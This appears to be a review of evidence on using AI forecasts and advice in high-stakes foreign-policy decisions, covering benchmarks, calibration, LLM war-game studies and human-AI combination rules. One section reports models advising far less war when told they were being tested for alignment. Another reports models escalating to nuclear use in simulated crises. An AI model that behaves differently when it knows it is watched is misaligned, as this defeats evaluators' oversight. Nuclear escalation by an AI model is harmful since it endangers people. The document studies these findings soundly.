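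Tournaments on the forecasting site Metaculus avoid this problem because people and AI systems answer the same questions at the same time. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be chance. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot. A year earlier, the gap between the teams had been 20 points. An AI system won a separate contest, the Metaculus Cup, for the first time in 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026).

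These scores all measure other things besides geopolitical skill. Half of the ForecastBench score comes from questions that a program generates from data on armed conflict, the economy, share prices and Wikipedia. AI systems have an advantage on these because they can quickly look up how often similar things have happened. The other half comes from questions on prediction markets and forecasting sites, and these are closer to what a minister would ask.

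On the market questions, though, forecasters also see the current market price. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) tested whether anyone did better than repeating that price. Of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench by August 11, 2026, 442 had scored worse than the price, and none, including the superforecasters, had clearly beaten it. A model can therefore earn a good score by staying near a price that many people have worked out. A minister who asks a model about a secret plan, or a crisis that began that morning, has no such price to give it.

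### Calibration and trends

A model can have a good Brier score and still be poorly calibrated. A model that always gives its favoured outcome 80 percent and is right 80 percent of the time has a Brier score of 0.16. Another model that always says 95 percent and is right 82.5 percent of the time gets the same score. A minister who took the second model's 95 percent literally would expect it to be wrong one time in 20, but it would be wrong more than one time in six.

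Calibration can also differ by subject. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes a study of about a million resolved questions. It found that forecasts on four platforms generally matched how often events happened, but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. The forecasts came from crowds rather than AI models, but a model's average calibration could also hide bias in particular subjects.

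*What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* provides direct evidence of miscalibration in a language model. The researchers gave GPT-4o ten years of monthly returns for a stock and asked for a range that would contain the next return 80 percent of the time. Its ranges contained the return only 69 percent of the time. Executives in earlier surveys did far worse. But a simple range from the 10th to the 90th percentile of the returns the model was given did better, containing the next return 78 percent of the time.

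The model also extrapolated recent trends. In 1,283 contests, the researchers showed it 12 weeks of returns for ten unnamed stocks and asked it to rank them for the coming week. It ranked recent winners higher, as human investors do. Returns in this data tended to reverse, so its rankings were worse than random ones. Asking the model to reason step by step or to avoid human biases did not fix this tendency, and the best prompt the researchers found reduced it by only about 30 percent.

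GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may extrapolate less. But models from different developers made the same mistake, which is a more lasting concern. Forecasts of the whole stock market from a Claude model and a Gemini model had correlations of 0.74 and 0.67, respectively, with GPT-4o's. If an adversary has backed down in three crises, three AI models might all predict that he will back down in a fourth, and a minister might take their agreement as confirmation.

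### From short-range forecasts to long-range and what-if questions

Most of the evidence for AI forecasting skill comes from short-range questions. The spring 2026 tournament on Metaculus scored 297 questions that resolved between January and May. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* points out that the ForecastBench questions resolved so far also lean toward the shortest horizons. Good Judgment has an interest in the matter because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but any new test will have this limitation at first.

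Errors that hardly affect a model's record on short-range forecasts can grow over longer periods. Suppose a ceasefire has a 3 percent chance of collapsing each month, and a model estimates 5 percent. The error adds only 0.0004 to the model's expected Brier score on monthly questions, too little to detect in any realistic record. Over two years, the true chance of collapse is 52 percent, but the model's monthly estimate implies 71 percent. The error then adds 0.036 to the expected score, about ninety times as much, and could change whether a minister sends peacekeepers.

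A model's record on short-range forecasts is good evidence about its long-range forecasts only if the same process drives both, that process stays stable, and the model's small errors don't accumulate. A forecast of next year's grain harvest might meet these conditions, but a forecast of who will govern the adversary in 2040 would not. Even forecasts a few months ahead can fail when a subject changes quickly. According to Alexander, AI solved one of mathematics' Millennium Problems in 2026, although leading forecasters that summer had put the chance of its doing so that year at 5 percent.

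Conditional, or what-if, questions create a different difficulty. A minister considering a blockade wants to know whether the adversary will back down if she orders it, and whether he would have done so anyway. The Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions about a year before Alexander wrote, and found AI systems significantly worse at them than at ordinary ones. The experts Alexander consulted expected gradual improvement but thought AI still trailed top superforecasters.

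An accurate answer to a conditional question can still mislead. Suppose half of all adversaries are weak and back down 70 percent of the time, while the rest are strong and back down 20 percent of the time. A blockade changes neither rate, but governments impose one in 80 percent of crises with weak adversaries and 20 percent of crises with strong ones. Adversaries will then back down in 60 percent of the crises with a blockade and 30 percent of those without. A model that reported these figures would be accurate, but the figures would make blockades appear to double the chance of success when they have no effect.

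*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) explains that causal forecasts are hard to check because a forecast can be correct for the action someone took but wrong for an action nobody took. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) gets around this with a simulated world that researchers can copy and rerun after changing one thing, such as a country's form of government. In a pilot with Claude Opus 4.5, adding a meaningless "if" clause to a question barely changed the model's Brier score, but adding a real change to the simulated world made the score much worse. The model evidently handled the wording but misjudged the consequences of the change.

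*WhatIf-Bench* (2026) found something similar with data from simulators of real systems. Every model forecast well when the future followed familiar patterns but lost much of its skill when the future was novel. The leading language models still did best overall, so the drop is no reason to prefer a simple statistical method. But a minister should give a model's what-if forecast less weight than its score on ordinary questions would justify, particularly if nobody has tried the policy before.

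### War games and crisis vignettes

Other researchers have given models decisions that are much more like a minister's, but these have no known correct answers. In *The Prompt War* (Chupilkin, 2025), the model plays a leader deciding whether to order a military intervention. The experiment combined five scenarios with seven facts, such as the chance of victory, public support and expected deaths, each set to high or low. This produced 640 vignettes. GPT-4o mini responded to each one 100 times, rating its willingness to invade from 0 to 100.

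The average rating was 35. High public support raised it by 26 points and a high chance of victory by 23. Heavy military losses, civilian deaths, economic damage and international condemnation each lowered it by about 5 to 10 points. The average for each model ranged from 2 for GPT-4o to 39 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so a government's choice of supplier could affect the advice more than any one of these factors.

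Models may also behave differently when someone is obviously testing them. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) gave 20 newer models 32 versions of a decision to start a war, with and without a one-sentence notice that they were being tested for alignment with human values. The notice lowered average willingness from 21 to 7. Willingness fell in every model, including one Gemini model where it dropped from 27 to almost zero.

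The sentence also changed which facts mattered most. The chance of success had the largest effect on 17 of the 20 models without it, while civilian deaths had the largest effect on 12 with it. The main reason was that the models gave less weight to success and public support, not that they consistently gave more to civilian deaths. Few real evaluators would tell a model so bluntly that it is being tested. Still, a ministry that vets a model with a formal safety test could approve it based on behaviour that the minister never sees in use.

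The same model can give different advice when asked the same question again. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy and put each version to eight models five times, with the options in random order. All five answers agreed on only 43 percent of the prompts about escalating a crisis. On 24 percent of these prompts, a model chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. A minister who asks once would not know that asking again might reverse the recommendation.

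Instability limits how accurate a model can be, even if nobody knows the right answer. If a model recommends a blockade in three runs out of five and negotiations in the other two, and one course is clearly better, it is right at most three times in five. But a stable model can still be wrong every time. In this benchmark, Gemini was the most consistent model in escalating crises and also chose to use nuclear weapons most often, though in only 1.9 percent of its answers.

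Some variation may be justified. Models chose nuclear options in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues decline to call this bias, because the two countries have different doctrines. Variation by language is harder to justify. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

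The multiple-choice format also affects the results. When the researchers reran a sample of prompts with "None of the above" as an extra option, models chose it in 40 of 136 answers, usually to combine the listed options or attach conditions to them. A real advisor can recommend talks backed by the threat of a blockade, so the test may make models look more rigid than they would be when advising a leader.

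Longer simulations show how advice can change as a crisis develops. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three models play rival nuclear-armed leaders in 21 games. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. On an escalation scale that ran up to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, GPT-5.2's typical peak was 175 in games without a deadline and 900 in games with one. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

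The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so time pressure may not be the only cause, and 21 games is a small sample. But a ministry that tested GPT-5.2 only on open-ended crises would have concluded that it was cautious, and might then have used it when an ultimatum was about to expire.

These experiments measure what a model tends to recommend, how much its recommendations vary, and what changes them. They can't show whether the recommendations were right, and Jensen and colleagues have no answers from human experts to compare with the models'. A model's apparent restraint in war games is therefore no reason for a minister to give its advice more weight, just as a general's caution is no reason to trust his forecasts.

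### Consistency checks

Staff can catch some errors in a model's forecasts without knowing what will happen, because probabilities must be consistent with each other. The chances that an event will and won't happen must sum to 1, and the chance that two events both happen can't exceed the chance of either one. To test a model's forecasts about a 90-day blockade, for example, staff could ask each question in a fresh session so that the model can't adjust its answers to match.

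| Question | Model's answer |
|---|---|
| Will the adversary back down? | 70% |
| Will the adversary fail to back down? | 45% |
| Will our main ally support the blockade throughout? | 40% |
| Will the adversary back down and the ally support it throughout? | 50% |
| If the ally supports it throughout, will the adversary back down? | 80% |
| If the ally withdraws, will the adversary back down? | 30% |

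The first two answers sum to 115 percent. The fourth is higher than the third, which is impossible. The last two imply that the overall chance of success is 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 30 = 50 percent, not 70. The last discrepancy is the most useful, because it suggests that the model's headline figure did not account for the ally.

Inconsistency lowers a forecaster's accuracy whatever happens. If staff lower the first two answers from 70 and 45 percent to 62.5 and 37.5 percent, the combined squared error falls by 0.011 whether or not the adversary backs down. This correction requires no new information about the adversary, but the gain is small. If he stands firm, the corrected answers still have a combined squared error of 0.78, compared with 0.50 for answering 50 percent to both.

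A wrong advisor can pass all these checks by reasoning coherently from a false premise. If a model wrongly assumes that the adversary's president is bluffing, its probabilities can be consistent with one another and still all be too high. The simplest checks may also stop catching many errors. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, observes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that AI forecasters have now learned that probabilities add up to 100 percent. Consulting more models would not expose the false premise if they all learned it from the same commentary, because each would pass the checks and their answers would agree. Leaders therefore have good reason to give a model less weight when it fails a consistency check, but only weak reason to give it more when it passes.

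### Early indicators

Staff can also break a strategic claim into parts that resolve within weeks. If a model gives a six-month blockade a 70 percent chance of success, staff can ask what should happen early on if it is going to work, and how likely each of those things would be if it is going to fail. Suppose the model gives these answers:

- Grain prices in the adversary's capital double within four weeks: 80 percent if the blockade will succeed, 60 percent if it will fail.
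- The adversary asks a neutral country to mediate within six weeks: 50 percent if it will succeed, 20 percent if it will fail.

Grain prices double, which multiplies the odds of success by 80/60 and raises the probability from 70 percent to 76. Six weeks then pass with no request for mediation, which multiplies the odds by 50/80 and lowers the probability to 66 percent. A request would instead have raised it to 89 percent. These last two figures assume that the two indicators are independent once we know whether the blockade will work.

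The grain price is a poor indicator of success because it would probably double whether or not the blockade worked. Before the blockade begins, staff should write down indicators for which the minister's and the model's forecasts differ. They can also score the model's forecasts of these indicators. A few crises with ten indicators each would provide more scored forecasts than the crises' outcomes alone, and those forecasts would be closely related to the strategic advice being tested.

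An AI adviser can make many correct forecasts before a disastrous mistake. In one of Payne's games, GPT-5.2 showed restraint for 18 turns. On turn 19, its opponent, Gemini, cited this pattern and predicted a large conventional mobilisation. GPT-5.2 instead chose an expanded nuclear campaign, which a random accident built into the game turned into all-out nuclear war. Anyone who had scored Gemini's forecasts against GPT-5.2's earlier restraint would have trusted Gemini most just before it got this one wrong.

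The blockade has the same weak point. A model may be right about ships, insurance and grain prices, because the economics are fairly predictable, but wrong about whether hunger will change the president's mind. Staff may also count grain prices, bread queues and rationing as three successes when all three reflect the same shortage. A second AI model is unlikely to help if it was trained on the same histories of blockades, since it would probably suggest the same indicators and omit the same one. Staff could get a more independent list of indicators from someone who thinks the blockade will fail.

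### Scoring advisors against their peers

Reciprocal scoring, in which forecasters predict one another's forecasts, is one way to assess an advisor when no outcome will ever arrive. Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data*, proposed another. Everyone answers a question and also predicts what share of the group will give each answer. Part of each person's score depends on how common their answer is compared with the group's predictions:

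information score = ln(actual share giving the answer / average predicted share)

The average here is a geometric mean. The rest of the score rewards accurate predictions about the group. Prelec proved that answering honestly is the best strategy if everyone else does the same.

*A Solution to the Single-Question Crowd Wisdom Problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) uses the same comparison to choose an answer. Its rule picks the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that is more common than people predicted. For example, when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, many people wrongly say "yes" and expect others to agree. People who know that the capital is Harrisburg also expect most others to say "yes". "No" therefore gets more votes than the group predicted, so the rule picks it even if most people vote "yes".

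To see why this works, suppose a ministry asks its analysts whether the adversary is bluffing. The public evidence suggests that he is, so 80 percent of analysts would say yes if he were bluffing and 60 percent even if he weren't. The analysts know these rates but not which situation they are in, so their predictions of the share saying yes will average somewhere between 60 and 80 percent, perhaps 75. If only 60 percent then say yes, which is fewer than they predicted, we can infer that the adversary is not bluffing. "No" has an information score of ln(40/25) = 0.47 and "yes" has ln(60/75) = −0.22.

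The method assumes that there are enough analysts for the shares to be stable, that they answer honestly, and that they understand how colleagues would respond in each situation. Above all, it assumes that the correct answer gets more votes than it would if it were false, which requires at least some analysts to have evidence that depends on the truth.

AI models that share training data can easily violate this last assumption. Suppose a ministry replaces its analysts with a hundred AI models that all draw on the same newspapers and have no access to the intercepts. Sixty of them might answer that the adversary is bluffing, whether he is or not. If the models predict each other's answers well, they will predict about 60 such answers, and any small difference between the actual and predicted counts will be noise. Running one model a hundred times has the same problem.

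Shared data can also make a false answer surprisingly popular. For example, 40 of the models might have learned from an obscure, mistaken report that the adversary's army has already mobilised. They answer that he is not bluffing, but predict that few other models will have learned of the report. The other 60 answer that he is bluffing and also predict that few will disagree. The share answering that he is not bluffing is then much higher than predicted, so the rule treats the 40 misinformed models as experts. A minister could detect this only by finding out where those models got their information.

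## Trials of calibration training and of stating probabilities as numbers

A minister decides how much weight to give an AI model's advice based partly on how accurate she thinks the model is and partly on how accurate she thinks she is herself. Calibration training aims to correct her opinion of her own accuracy. In its standard form, people give probabilities, see how often they were right, and try again. Researchers have tested this and shorter versions on officials, doctors and students. They have also tested whether stating probabilities as numbers instead of words helps.

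### How overconfident officials are

Friedman's *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* presents the largest body of evidence. Between 2015 and 2023, 1,894 officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners made 63,130 estimates of the chance that a statement was true. They were attending four colleges for military officers and civilian officials, and 73 percent were on active military duty. Each assessed 30 to 40 statements, one of which was that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined.

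| Officials' estimate | Share of those statements that were true |
|---|---|
| 90 percent | 57 percent |
| 10 percent | 32 percent |
| "Almost certain" | 68 percent |
| "Remote chance" | 12 percent |

When officials gave a probability of 0 or 100 percent, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. They were also much more overconfident than the volunteers in the Good Judgment Project, a large US forecasting tournament. When the volunteers gave a probability of 95 percent, they were right about 85 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent for the officials.

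The officials knew something, since they generally gave higher probabilities to true statements than to false ones, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit. Their average Brier score was 0.280 on the scale from 0 to 1, worse than the 0.250 they would have got by answering 50 percent every time. The claims they called 90 percent likely would score about 0.35, compared with about 0.25 if they had said 57 percent.

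These were quick survey answers, and officials presumably take more care over real decisions. Friedman treats the results as a measure of intuition. They are relevant here because a minister's estimate before she sees any advice may also be intuitive.

### A bias toward believing statements

The officials were especially prone to believe false statements. Their 90 percent claims were off by 33 percentage points, and their 10 percent claims by 22. To check that the choice of statements hadn't caused this, Friedman gave some participants a statement and others its opposite. For example, some estimated the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The average answers to the two statements should sum to about 100 percent. Across 280 such pairs, the sum averaged 110 percent, and it exceeded 100 percent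 in 244 of them.

This may be because people find it easier to imagine how a statement could be true than how it could be false, or because they tend to agree with whatever someone puts to them. Either way, the wording of a question could shift a minister's first estimate before any advisor is involved. Her estimate of a blockade's chance of success may start about 5 points too high if her staff ask whether it will succeed, and too low if they ask whether it will fail.

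Friedman recommends dividing the probability among several explanations instead of judging only one. In 2002, US analysts concluded that Iraq was importing aluminium tubes to enrich uranium, but the tubes were for conventional rockets. Asking how likely each use was might have made the analysts take the rocket explanation more seriously.

### Two minutes of training

The officials could take only one survey, so Friedman could not give them feedback and test them again. Instead, a random group of 689 spent two minutes, on average, reading an explanation before they began. They read that earlier participants had been overconfident, saw this on a graph, and learned that almost all of those participants would have scored better by being less certain of every answer. Another 643 officials went straight to the questions.

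The officials who read the explanation had an average Brier score of 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the others. This closed about 40 percent of the gap between the untrained officials and someone who always answers 50 percent. That is a good result for two minutes of training, but the trained officials still did worse than if they had answered 50 percent every time.

Almost all of the improvement came from officials making more cautious estimates. The average distance between their estimates and 50 percent fell from 28 points to 23. There is little sign that the training made officials better at telling true statements from false ones, an ability a minister needs to know when to overrule an AI model.

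### Analysts who were too cautious

Telling everyone to be less certain helps only if everyone is overconfident. Mandel and Barnes examined 1,514 forecasts by the Middle East division of Canada's intelligence secretariat and found the analysts systematically underconfident. All nineteen of Friedman's groups of officials were overconfident, including those at the Canadian Forces College, so nationality is unlikely to explain the difference. The analysts were specialists making forecasts as part of their work, whereas the officials were answering a survey on a wide range of subjects. Smaller studies of US intelligence have found overconfidence on some subjects and underconfidence on others.

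*Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* warns that telling analysts to beware of overconfidence may make them underconfident. An analyst who says 80 percent about events that happen 90 percent of the time has an expected Brier score of 0.10. If training persuades her to say 60 percent instead, her expected score worsens to 0.18.

In *Improving medical residents' self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy*, 34 medical residents received feedback on their diagnoses and 35 did not. The feedback had no detectable effect on residents' calibration overall, but it made them less sure of their correct diagnoses. A cabinet office should therefore measure its ministers' calibration before trying to correct it.

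A minister may also misread the difference between her own confidence and her analysts'. If her analysts assign a 70 percent probability to events that happen 80 percent of the time, and she assigns 90 percent to claims that are true 57 percent of the time, she will appear better informed than they are.

### Why overconfidence lowers the weight of advice

The formula for the best weight shows how overconfidence can lead to discounting. Suppose the minister and an AI model make independent errors with a spread of 10 days each when they estimate how long a port can hold out. The best weight for the model's advice is then 0.5. If she believes her own spread is only 8 days, the formula gives 64/164, or 0.39, which is the average weight in laboratory experiments. A little overconfidence is therefore enough to produce typical discounting, although other causes could too.

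This works only if she overrates herself more than she overrates the model. If she thinks both spreads are 8, the weight returns to 0.5, and her only mistake is to be too sure of the result. Friedman advises officials to apply the same correction to other people's advice as to their own judgments. A minister trained to do so might become better calibrated and still give the model the same weight as before.

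Training can also change the measured weight a leader gives to advice without changing her final estimate. Suppose the model estimates a 50 percent chance of a successful blockade. Before training, she starts at 90 percent and moves to 78, a weight of 0.3. After training, she starts at 78 and ignores the model, so her weight is 0. Researchers who measured only the weight would conclude that training had made her worse at taking advice.

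### Does calibration training change how people use advice?

No published experiment appears to have trained leaders' calibration and then measured the weight they gave an advisor. The closest experiments measured whether students and online volunteers consulted or followed advice.

In *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), 249 people solved logic problems with help from an AI system that was right two-thirds of the time. Those who overestimated their scores switched to the AI's answer in 32 percent of disagreements, compared with 53 percent for those who estimated their scores correctly. This is weak evidence that overconfidence causes people to reject advice, because the scores included answers given after seeing the advice. Rejecting good advice lowered a person's score, which made them more likely to be counted as having overestimated their score.

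About half of the participants also received a tutorial that showed them their mistakes on four problems. The tutorial had no significant effect on how they used the AI's advice. Participants who had misjudged their scores judged them more accurately afterward, but people who misjudge their scores by an unusually large amount tend to be closer the next time even without a tutorial.

Sieck and Arkes (2005), in *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect*, had more success, but only on their third attempt. Students read five facts about a prospective juror and predicted whether that person favoured physician-assisted suicide. They could click a button to see the prediction of a statistical equation that was right 77 percent of the time. In the first two experiments, neither telling students the correct answers nor showing them a graph of their calibration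 reduced their overconfidence.

In the third experiment, 75 students made 60 predictions without the equation. About half then had to study graphs of their calibration and answer questions from memory, including how much they should adjust their confidence. When the equation became available, these students looked at it on 68 percent of trials, compared with 48 percent for the others. Their answers matched it 87 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for the others, and 68 percent of their predictions were correct, compared with 64 percent.

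This is the best evidence that correcting overconfidence makes people use advice more. The training may not work as well for a minister, because the feedback came from the same task that the students were about to do. Even after the training, students who went against the equation overestimated how often they had been right by about 35 percentage points, as did students without the training.

Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, ran a similar test with an AI system that stated its confidence. They asked 117 people to predict incomes from personal profiles, and gave about half of them feedback on their calibration beforehand. The training did not significantly change how often people switched to the AI's answer when they disagreed with it, but trained participants rejected correct advice less often. Their final answers were also more accurate, partly because their first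 answers had improved.

The trained participants also tended to follow whichever was more confident, themselves or the AI. This helped when the AI's confidence was a good guide to its accuracy, but when the AI's confidence was misleading, they made more mistakes than untrained participants. A minister who has learned to doubt herself could therefore defer to a model whose stated confidence is 98 percent but whose accuracy is 82 percent. Ma and colleagues recommend checking the AI's calibration before training its users.

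Advice can also undo some of the training. If agreement makes people too sure, as in *The Bad Thing About Good Advice*, a minister may give a well-calibrated first estimate but become overconfident after seeing a similar estimate from a model. Trainers should therefore score her final estimates too.

### Reading probabilities as numbers

Many intelligence agencies prefer words such as "likely" to numerical probabilities, partly because they fear numbers would make guesses look scientific and encourage leaders to take risks. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested this concern on 407 national security officials and about 3,000 online volunteers. In one scenario, ISIS holds three American aid workers. Some participants read that the hostages were "likely" to be in a certain compound and that, if so, special forces were "very likely"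 to rescue them alive. Others read that the chances were 65 and 80 percent. Everyone rated their support for the raid, and for waiting for more information, on seven-point scales.

Stating probabilities as numbers made the online volunteers more cautious, lowering their support for action by 0.45 points across three scenarios. Among 199 officials who read only the hostage scenario, support for the raid fell from 5.3 to 4.5, and support for waiting rose from 3.1 to 4.1. But in the main group of 208 officials, who read all three scenarios, support for action fell by only 0.1 points, which could easily be due to chance. The evidence that numbers make people more cautious is therefore weaker for officials than for the volunteers.

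The numbers may also have conveyed worse odds than the words did. Participants read either that the raid was "unlikely" to harm civilians or that there was a 35 percent chance it would. According to earlier research that the paper cites, people typically take "unlikely" to mean about 16 percent. Even if this difference explains the whole effect, it is a good reason for an AI model to give a minister numbers, because she can't tell whether "unlikely" means 16 percent or 35 percent.

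Numbers also let a minister combine probabilities. The raid succeeds only if the hostages are in the compound and the soldiers get them out, which has a chance of 0.65 × 0.80, or 52 percent. She couldn't calculate that from "likely" and "very likely". The experiment doesn't show whether participants made this calculation or just disliked numbers. More caution is also not always better, because a minister who waits for information that nobody can get may lose the chance to act.

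### Giving probabilities as numbers

In a second experiment, participants estimated the chances that statements about world affairs were true, using either percentages or seven verbal terms. Officials who used percentages had Brier scores about 14 percent worse than those who used words. Their estimates were also more extreme, averaging 26 percentage points from 50 percent, compared with 19 for those who used words.

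The worst assessors accounted for most of the difference. Among officials who scored better than the median, using numbers had no significant effect. The size of the penalty also depends on how researchers convert words into probabilities. The penalty fell to 6 percent when Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser used people's typical interpretations of the words instead of their own method. Officials were also overconfident when they used words. In the later study, almost a third of the statements they called "almost certain" were false.

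Converting more practiced forecasters' numerical probabilities into words loses information. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017) rounded 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project to match common verbal categories, including ones recommended to intelligence analysts. The rounding consistently made the forecasts less accurate.

Even a small loss of accuracy can change a decision. If seven verbal terms divide the scale equally, "unlikely" covers about 29 to 43 percent. If the minister's threshold for ordering a blockade were again one in three, she would need to know whether "unlikely" meant 30 percent or 40.

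These findings suggest that a minister should state her first estimate as a number, but only after some training. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser think training could remove much of the penalty for using numbers, although they did not test this.

### How long training lasts

Friedman tested officials immediately after they read the explanation, so his experiment can't show whether the effect lasted until the next day. The effect of feedback on the students may not have lasted even an hour. Sieck and Arkes suspect that the feedback in their second experiment failed because students had stopped thinking about it by the time they made their next set of predictions.

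Longer programmes have better results. In the Good Judgment Project, volunteers randomly assigned to an hour of online training made significantly better forecasts than those who received none, and Friedman says some of the project's training produced lasting improvements. But the outcomes of the events they forecast became known, so the volunteers could keep learning from their mistakes. Weather forecasters can too, and *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* cites them as an example of good calibration among people who get frequent feedback. These findings don't show how long the benefits of training would last for a minister who never finds out whether she was right.

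Her staff could avoid the question by repeating the training before every important estimate, since it takes only two minutes. But nobody knows whether the explanation would still work the tenth time she read it.

### From questions with answers to questions without them

Calibration training needs questions with known answers, so a minister would have to practise on one kind of question and apply what she learned to another. Friedman's officials showed the same underlying bias on facts and forecasts, and some evidence suggests that it extends to questions without known answers. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser included five questions that nobody could settle at the time, such as whether senior members of Pakistan's intelligence services had known where Osama bin Laden was hiding. Officials' answers to these were distributed much like their other answers, so they were apparently no more cautious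 when nobody could prove them wrong.

That doesn't prove they were equally overconfident, because nobody can score those five answers. The direction of the error can also change with the subject. In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, people who predicted the results of American football games expected to get 59 percent right and got 61 percent. A minister who learned from factual quizzes to lower her 90 percent estimates to 60 might be correcting by the right amount when she judges an adversary's intentions, or by far too much.

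The experiments also don't show that the benefit of training carries over to other kinds of questions. To test this, researchers could train officials only on present facts and then score their forecasts a year later. If training still helped despite the delay and the different kind of question, it would be more reasonable to expect it to help on questions that never resolve.

One calibration technique doesn't require knowing the correct answers. In an earlier experiment by Ma and colleagues, some participants had to give reasons why their prediction might be wrong before stating their confidence. This improved their calibration, though they found it more demanding than the other methods. A minister could do the same with her estimate of whether an adversary will back down. But Ma and colleagues did not test the technique with AI advice, and its record on forecasts is mixed. Sieck and Arkes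 report that writing down reasons for and against an answer reduced overconfidence in a 1980 experiment on general knowledge, but a 1982 experiment on forecasting found no such benefit.

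## Trials of procedures for combining human and AI judgment

Training tries to improve the person who weighs the advice. A leader's staff can also change the procedure, by deciding who answers first, who sees whose answer, and whether a person or a fixed rule combines them. *Beyond AI advice* examines the most radical change, which is to stop giving people AI advice and collect human and AI judgments separately. Its rule, the hybrid confirmation tree, works as follows:

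1. A person and an AI system answer the same question, and neither sees the other's answer.
2. If they agree, their answer stands.
3. If they disagree, a second person, who has not seen the AI's answer either, breaks the tie.

The researchers applied the rule to ten existing datasets containing about 41,000 judgments by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and false headlines, classifying reviews, and predicting whether offenders would be rearrested. For each case, the researchers combined the AI's answer with those of every possible pair of people who had worked without AI. In all ten datasets, the rule was more accurate than people who had seen the AI's advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points and by about 4.5 points overall. Because this was a re-analysis, no tie-breaker knew that their answer would settle a dispute.

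The rule was more accurate than people with advice because tie-breakers sided with the AI more often, not because they were better at spotting its mistakes. People who disagreed with the AI's advice adopted it 34 percent of the time when it was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. Tie-breakers chose the AI's answer 71 percent of the time when it was right and 53 percent when it was wrong. This raised accuracy overall because the AI was right in 77 percent of cases. The rule was 10.4 points more accurate than people with advice when the AI was right and 11.9 points less accurate when it was wrong. If those gaps held, the rule would stop helping once the AI's accuracy fell below about 53 percent.

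The rule also beat AI advice that came with explanations in 11 of 16 comparisons. It did worse in three, all on detecting fake hotel reviews, a task people without help got right only 51 percent of the time. Tie-breakers add little when they are guessing, and a minister's colleagues may be close to guessing about an adversary's intentions.

### What the rule assumes

*Beyond AI advice* includes a simple model of both procedures. The accuracy of a person who receives advice is the sum of three probabilities:

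accuracy = both right + (person right, AI wrong, advice rejected) + (person wrong, AI right, advice taken)

Suppose a minister is right on 60 percent of yes-or-no questions, such as whether an adversary will back down, and an AI model is right on 75 percent. When the model contradicts her, she accepts its answer half the time, whether it is right or wrong. She is then right 67.5 percent of the time (45 + 7.5 + 15). If she and the model answer separately and a colleague who is also right 60 percent of the time breaks ties, the final answer is right 72 percent of the time (45 + 9 + 18). If she always follows the model, she is right 75 percent of the time.

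The 0.675 holds if she can't tell good advice from bad. If she accepted 70 percent of the correct advice that contradicted her and only 30 percent of the incorrect advice, she would reach 0.765 and do better than both alternatives. The 0.72 holds if the colleague is as good as she is, has not heard the model's answer, and makes unrelated mistakes. The 0.75 doesn't depend on the people, but she would have to know that the model is right 75 percent of the time before she could sensibly choose to follow it. When nobody can check the advice, she doesn't know which row of this table applies to her.

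| AI's accuracy | Minister with advice | Separate answers and a tie-breaker | Always following the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 67.5% | 72.0% | 75% |
| 65% | 62.5% | 67.2% | 65% |
| 55% | 57.5% | 62.4% | 55% |
| 45% | 52.5% | 57.6% | 45% |

With these numbers, always following the AI beats the tie-breaker only if the AI is right more than about 69 percent of the time. The tie-breaker improves on the minister's own 60 percent as long as the AI is right more than half the time. A leader who is unsure how accurate the AI is therefore has some reason to prefer the tie-breaker, because it limits the damage if the AI is poor. But it also loses much of the advantage of an excellent AI. If the AI were right 90 percent of the time, the tie-breaker would be right only 79 percent of the time.

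The rule is weakest when the minister and the AI make the same mistakes, because the procedure ends when they agree and no second person checks the answer. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 10 percent of questions, and they are right 82 percent of the time when they agree. If they instead rely on the same reports and are both wrong on 20 percent of questions, they are right only 73 percent of the time when they agree.

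### Geopolitical forecasts and the leader's role

None of those ten datasets involved foreign affairs, but *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) tested the same rule on six datasets that included two sets of geopolitical forecasts. The AI was a statistical model in one set, which had 52 questions, and a language model in the other, which had 422 questions from ForecastBench. In all six datasets, the rule was more accurate than a majority vote of three people, by 2.3 to 10.4 points, and needed 28 to 44 percent fewer human judgments. However, the AI alone was more accurate than the rule in all six, though for the forecasts nobody could be sure of this until the questions resolved.

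The rule can also reflect which mistake a leader fears more. An AI model usually gives a probability, and staff have to choose the threshold at which it counts as a "yes". If missing an attack would be much worse than mobilising for nothing, they could count any probability above 20 percent as a "yes". If the threshold is so low that the AI always counts as a "yes", one person's warning is enough, and if it is so high that the AI never does, both people have to agree.

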